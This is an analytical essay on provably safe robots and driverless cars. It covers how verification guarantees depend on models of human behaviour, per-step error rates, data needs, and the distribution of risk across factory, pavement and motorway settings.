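### Proposals for AI with a proof of safety

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that safety-critical AI systems need quantitative guarantees and that testing alone can't provide them. As in ordinary verification, a verifier would check the system against a specification and a model of its surroundings, which the paper calls a world model.

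They doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both understandable and highly accurate, since such a model would amount to an artificial general intelligence. They suggest a nondeterministic world model instead, which would list "a set or class" of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier would check the specification for every combination of them. They also want the world model to err on the side of including too much, but only "if feasible". This is close to the weak claim, because it asks for a guarantee over a stated set and doesn't require the set to contain every physically possible movement.

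A sound guarantee need not cover the worst thing a person could do, because Dalrymple and colleagues allow each behaviour in the human model's set to be random. Suppose a robot car is about to merge, and a collision is certain if the driver behind speeds up. The model contains three kinds of driver, who speed up with probabilities of one in a million, one in 100,000 and one in 10,000. If the specification allows a collision risk of one in 1,000, the merge passes for all three. The verifier has covered the most dangerous kind of driver in the set without requiring the merge to be safe when that driver speeds up. The merge would fail if the set also included a driver who was certain to speed up.

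Dalrymple and colleagues come closest to the strong claim at the top of their scale for world models, which runs from 0 to 5. At level 0, the developer has no explicit model. At level 5, the specification has to hold in every possible world, so the developer doesn't need one. They rank level 5 as the safest, if anyone could achieve it. They write that a developer might reach it for sensors, but that for social phenomena "you will not be able to use that rigour". They therefore expect developers to mix levels within one system.

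Their sketch of a driverless car follows this advice. The car works in a specified set of scenarios and uses probabilistic models of other road users, partly learned from data. Outside those scenarios, a backup system maintains a smaller core of safety rules under weaker assumptions about the surroundings.

Sanjit Seshia, one of the paper's 17 authors, also co-wrote the earlier warning that an overly long list of behaviours would bury engineers in spurious bug reports. The proposal to model people nondeterministically is compatible with that warning if the list is bounded or its members carry probabilities. *Verifying Robustness of Human-Aware Autonomous Cars* (Sadigh, Sastry and Seshia, 2019) describes adversarial models of people as potentially "extremely conservative". None of these papers defends the strong claim.

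### Assumptions that a robot can check

Seshia and colleagues proposed in 2017 that engineers work backwards from the system to its assumptions. They would ask what has to be true of rush-hour traffic for a car to be safe, instead of trying to describe the traffic itself. The car would then check whether these assumptions hold while it drives. Ideally the assumptions would rule out as little as possible. They should also be simple enough for the car to explain to a human operator why it may be unable to keep its guarantee.

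*Introspective Environment Modeling* (Seshia, 2019) gives the example of an automated car driving at 20 metres per second past a slow line of five cars in the next lane, any of which might pull out. The automated car needs 40 metres to stop. Lanes are three metres wide and cars are two, so there is one metre between the automated car and the line. Seshia concludes that the automated car can avoid a collision if the nearest car in the line moves sideways at less than 1 metre per second and the next one at less than 0.5. The other three are beyond the braking distance, so they may do anything. The automated car measures these speeds every few milliseconds.

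The example also shows how easily a hand-made assumption can be wrong. Seshia gives the automated car two seconds to stop, which is the time it takes to travel 40 metres without braking. Braking evenly to a stop over that distance takes four seconds. Another car near the far end of the 40 metres would then have twice as long to drift across the one-metre gap, and could cause a collision by drifting at little more than 0.25 metres per second. The automated car could therefore crash even after confirming that its assumption held.

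Seshia calls the manual reasoning tedious and wants computers to do it. He describes a method for a road divided into squares, on which car A has to keep car B in sight while car C may cut in between. A computer builds a graph of all the ways the other cars could make A fail. It then searches for a small set of moves to rule out, each at least a chosen number of steps before any failure. In the example it found three. If A detects one of these moves, it hands control to its human driver. Seshia acknowledges that the method is hard to scale up, needs a road that engineers can sensibly divide into squares, and uses a highly simplified model of the sensors.

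He expects that a specification with no assumptions about the surroundings will usually be impossible to meet, so the practical question is which assumptions to make. He says the car must be able to check an assumption quickly, and any assumption that fails must do so well before the car is in danger.

The second condition is hard to meet when people are involved. Suppose the nearest car in Seshia's example is 20 metres ahead and barely moving, and it suddenly moves sideways at 2 metres per second. It closes the one-metre gap in half a second. Even if the automated car starts braking at once at 5 metres per second squared, it hits the other car at about 14 metres per second. The monitor would detect the broken assumption immediately, but too late for the car to avoid the collision. The monitors that widen their limits after a surprise have the same problem.

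The system also cannot simply shut down when an assumption fails. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous, so the car needs a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state. If that means stopping in the middle of a junction, the backup also needs assumptions about people.

### Adding up the risk

A conditional guarantee leaves two ways for harm to occur. Either somebody breaks the assumption, or the system does harm although everyone keeps to it. The total risk therefore has an upper limit:

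*P*(harm) ≤ *P*(assumption fails) + *P*(harm while the assumption holds)

Engineers estimate the first term from data about people. The proof addresses the second term, which would be zero if the hardware and software always behaved as modelled.

Suppose somebody breaks the assumption on one trip in 10,000, and brake failures cause harm on one trip in a million even when everybody keeps to it. Then at most 101 trips per million are harmful. The actual risk may be much lower, because breaking the assumption often does no damage. If it leads to harm only one time in 50, the total is three harmful trips per million.

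The same inequality shows what goes wrong with an unrestricted adversary. As designers add behaviours to the human model, people break the assumption less often, and the first term shrinks. But once the model includes so many behaviours that no plan is safe against it, as with the car between two hostile drivers, designers can no longer prove any limit on the second term, even though the assumption almost always holds.

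For long periods of operation, Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula. Suppose a proof covers *n* steps, and the world model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step. The system then meets its specification with a probability of at least

(1 − *ε*)ⁿ

A robot that makes ten decisions a second reaches a million steps in 28 hours. A fleet of 1,000 such robots takes 360 million steps in a ten-hour day.

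| *ε* per step | One robot, a million steps | 1,000 robots, one day |
|---|---|---|
| one in a million | 37% | almost 0 |
| one in a billion | 99.9% | 70% |
| one in a trillion | 99.9999% | 99.96% |

At an error rate of one in a million, the single robot's guarantee falls to 37% after little more than a day. At one in a billion, the fleet would have a model error about every three days on average. These figures are lower limits on safety, since a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm.

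The formula also requires *ε* to hold at every step, whatever happened before. If *ε* is only an average over many runs, the guarantee falls to 1 − *nε*, which is zero for the single robot when *ε* is one in a million. For example, if every run of a million steps contained exactly one error at a random step, each step would have a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, but no run would be error-free.

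### Whether data on people can support such a number

If *N* independent observations contain no violation, the true violation rate is below about 3/*N* with 95% confidence. To support an *ε* of one in a billion, a developer would therefore need three billion steps without a violation, or about 83,000 hours.

A large fleet can collect that much. Waymo's 170.7 million driverless miles amount to about 8.5 million hours at an average of 20 miles per hour. Recording 83,000 hours in which nobody breaks the assumption is harder. A violation every 100 hours would give an *ε* of about one in 3.6 million, and more data would only make the estimate of that rate more precise. To reach one in a billion, the developer would have to loosen the assumption until people broke it only once in 28,000 hours.

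Data can therefore support a very small *ε* for loose limits, such as a top speed that hardly anyone on foot exceeds, but not for the assumption that people will make room for a robot. People often didn't make room in the trials where they carried blocks across a cramped room.

Recordings also show only how people behaved in the past. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that has covered a million miles without a test driver stepping in. Its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but that estimate may no longer hold if other drivers get used to such cars and become more aggressive around them. They advise developers to assume that conditions will change, particularly because powerful AI systems will create new situations. One of their remedies is to certify a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or shut down safely.

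A critic could take these problems as a reason to give up on modelling people. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't provide the missing value of *ε*.

### Why designers might still want the worst case

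Small errors in a human model can cause a crash. Sadigh and colleagues studied a robot car that predicts a driver by assuming the driver maximises a reward it has learned from recorded driving. They let the driver's true reward for any path differ from the learned one by up to *δ*, and searched for the driver's most damaging path.

Suppose the learned reward is 1.0 for yielding and 0.8 for holding speed. With *δ* = 0.11, the true rewards could both be 0.90, or even slightly favour holding speed, so the car has to prepare for a driver who doesn't yield. With *δ* = 0.05, yielding is always better, so the car can rule out a driver who holds speed. In general, the car has to consider every path whose learned reward is within 2*δ* of the best.

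In two simulated driving scenarios, Sadigh and colleagues found that collisions became possible at *δ* = 0.11 and *δ* = 0.025. These numbers are in units of the learned reward, so by themselves they don't show how unusual such a driver would be. To estimate a realistic *δ*, Sadigh and colleagues propose repeatedly asking people which of two trajectories they prefer and choosing a value that covers most of the resulting errors, though some drivers would still fall outside it.

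This result is evidence against relying on a single learned prediction. As a remedy, Sadigh and colleagues test a worst-case search over a set of drivers that is again bounded, because it includes only those who resemble the learned model.

A more serious argument is that a good planner may favor plans that are unsafe in ways its model of people leaves out. Suppose a delivery robot's verifier accepts 1,000 routes, ten of which are dangerous because the model leaves out children running from a school gate. A robot that picked a route at random would choose a dangerous one 1% of the time. If those ten are also the fastest, a robot that always picks the fastest route will choose a dangerous one every time, even if nobody designed it to look for mistakes in the model.

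Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a similar effect using Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They are concerned with safety specifications that replace harm with something easier to measure, but the reasoning also applies to human models. Developers therefore have to measure *ε* around the robot they intend to deploy, rather than take it from recordings made around human drivers or an older planner. They also have to measure it again whenever they improve the planner.

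Some people will also look for gaps on purpose. A vandal who knows that a car is designed to handle other drivers braking at up to 8 metres per second squared can try to brake harder. It then doesn't matter how often ordinary drivers do so by accident. Dalrymple and colleagues consider testing inadequate in such settings because an attacker may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs.

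These arguments support worst-case treatment within the human model, and a wider model where a strong planner or an attacker is likely to exploit what the model leaves out. They don't help when no plan is safe in the worst case. An AI system that gives advice would have the same difficulty as the robot in the crowd. If its human model let users do anything with an answer, the verifier would have to reject every answer, even a train timetable, which somebody could use to lie in wait for a passenger.

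The severity of the harm matters too. An operator can make up for a delay but can't bring back someone who has died. Designers can therefore use different models of human behaviour for different harms. A 30-kilogram delivery robot moving at 1 metre per second carries 15 joules of kinetic energy, while a 1,500-kilogram car moving at 13 metres per second carries about 127,000. It is reasonable to let the robot risk touching someone who lunges at it, while requiring the car to leave room for much less likely movements.

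### What an unusable guarantee costs

When no plan is safe against every behavior the human model allows, the robot has to use a fallback that the proof doesn't cover. If this happens 95% of the time on a busy street, the guarantee applies only to the other 5%. A robot with a narrower human model may have a weaker guarantee, but if it has a certified plan for most of the day, it operates under that guarantee far more often.

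The fallback can also do harm. Dalrymple and colleagues tentatively define an action as harmful if it leads to a worse outcome than is normal for the situation and a different action would have led to a better one. Suppose crossing a road normally rates 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and being stuck in the road because a robot is standing on the kerb ramp rates 0.3. If the ramp would have been free had the robot driven on, then by this definition the robot caused harm by stopping, although it touched nobody. A verifier that used this definition couldn't treat standing still as safe by default.

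A specification that forbids only collisions doesn't reveal whether the robot will freeze. Suppose the robot must also cross the room within five minutes, whatever people do. Verification fails, with a counterexample in which somebody stands in the way for five minutes. The designers must either exclude such a person from the model or accept that the robot won't always arrive on time.

Tumova and colleagues warn that having the robot revise its plans as people move may not be enough to avoid this choice. A plan that prepares for every change in advance may perform poorly, while a robot that reacts to changes as they occur may have no response that provably meets its specification. They regard how to balance the two as an open question.

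### Who bears the risk when people are expected to yield

A robot that counts on people to make room saves time for its owner and customers, but the people around it bear the risk that the assumption is wrong. That risk is greater for people who can't step aside quickly, such as a person on crutches, and for those who may not notice the robot, such as a blind pedestrian or a small child.

Suppose a developer finds that people fail to make room in only one encounter in 1,000. If all these failures involve the 2% of people who can't move aside in time, the assumption fails in one of every 20 of their encounters. They would also meet the same robots day after day. An average *ε* hides this difference, so a developer who relies on people yielding should measure *ε* separately for those least able to yield.

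Including these people in the human model is a better solution where the robot can still operate with the extra caution this requires. The set would then contain pedestrians who keep walking at their own pace and never react to the robot. It would be much smaller than the unrestricted set, because it would exclude people who sprint at the robot or chase it. The robot could pass the unreactive pedestrians in a wide space, though it might have to wait at a doorway.

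A robot that freezes also burdens bystanders, sometimes the same people who are at risk of contact. Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user in Pittsburgh, was in danger because a robot stood still. Neither the operator nor the verifier can decide how much risk of contact people should accept in return for fewer blocked ramps. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that the specification should reflect society's criteria for risk, ideally chosen through collective deliberation. They expect regulators and the public to be able to challenge a developer's assumptions once these are explicit, but this helps a pedestrian less if they never learn what the robot assumes about them.

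### A factory cell, a pavement and a motorway

Where a robot works largely determines whether it can still be useful when its designers treat people as unrestricted adversaries. Suppose a robot arm works in a fenced cell, and opening the gate cuts its power. The arm takes half a second to stop. Someone who runs in at 6 metres per second covers three metres in that time, so if the gate is four metres beyond the arm's reach, they can't get to the arm before it stops. The arm can work at full speed while people outside the fence do whatever they like.

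Stopping also takes up little of the arm's time here. If workers open the gate ten times in an eight-hour shift, for three minutes each time, the arm is stopped for about 6% of the shift. The guarantee still assumes that the switch works, that nobody climbs over the fence, and that nobody is inside when the gate closes. But the fence physically prevents movements that a designer would otherwise have to leave out of the model.

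On a pavement, the answer depends on how many people are about. A robot moving at 1 metre per second that must be at rest before anyone touches it needs 7.2 metres of clearance from people who may run and 2.1 metres from people who only walk. The table shows how much of the time nobody is within each distance if the robot drives down the middle of a pavement three metres wide, with people scattered at random.

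| People per square metre | Clear for people who may run | Clear for people who only walk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 42% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 32% |

On the quieter pavement, a robot that guards against runners could drive at full speed almost half the time. It could also creep at 10 centimetres per second with only 1.2 metres of clearance. That may be acceptable for a night delivery, as long as the robot doesn't stop in somebody's way. On the busier pavement, it would hardly ever reach full speed, and even with the model that excludes running, it would have to drive more slowly most of the time.

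Designers can't assume an unrestricted adversary on a motorway. Suppose a robot car five metres long is overtaking a 16-metre lorry at a relative speed of 5 metres per second, with 1.5 metres between them and a barrier on the other side. The two vehicles are side by side for 4.2 seconds. If the lorry can accelerate sideways at 2 metres per second squared, it can close the gap in 1.2 seconds. A robot car halfway along the lorry can't get clear in that time, whether it brakes at 8 metres per second squared or accelerates at 3.

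A car that had to be safe against such a driver could never overtake in this way. It couldn't prevent others from overtaking it either, and stopping in a motorway lane would be more dangerous than driving on. Designers can guarantee safety only if they assume that drivers stay roughly in their lanes, or if a road authority builds a wall between the robot car and everyone else.
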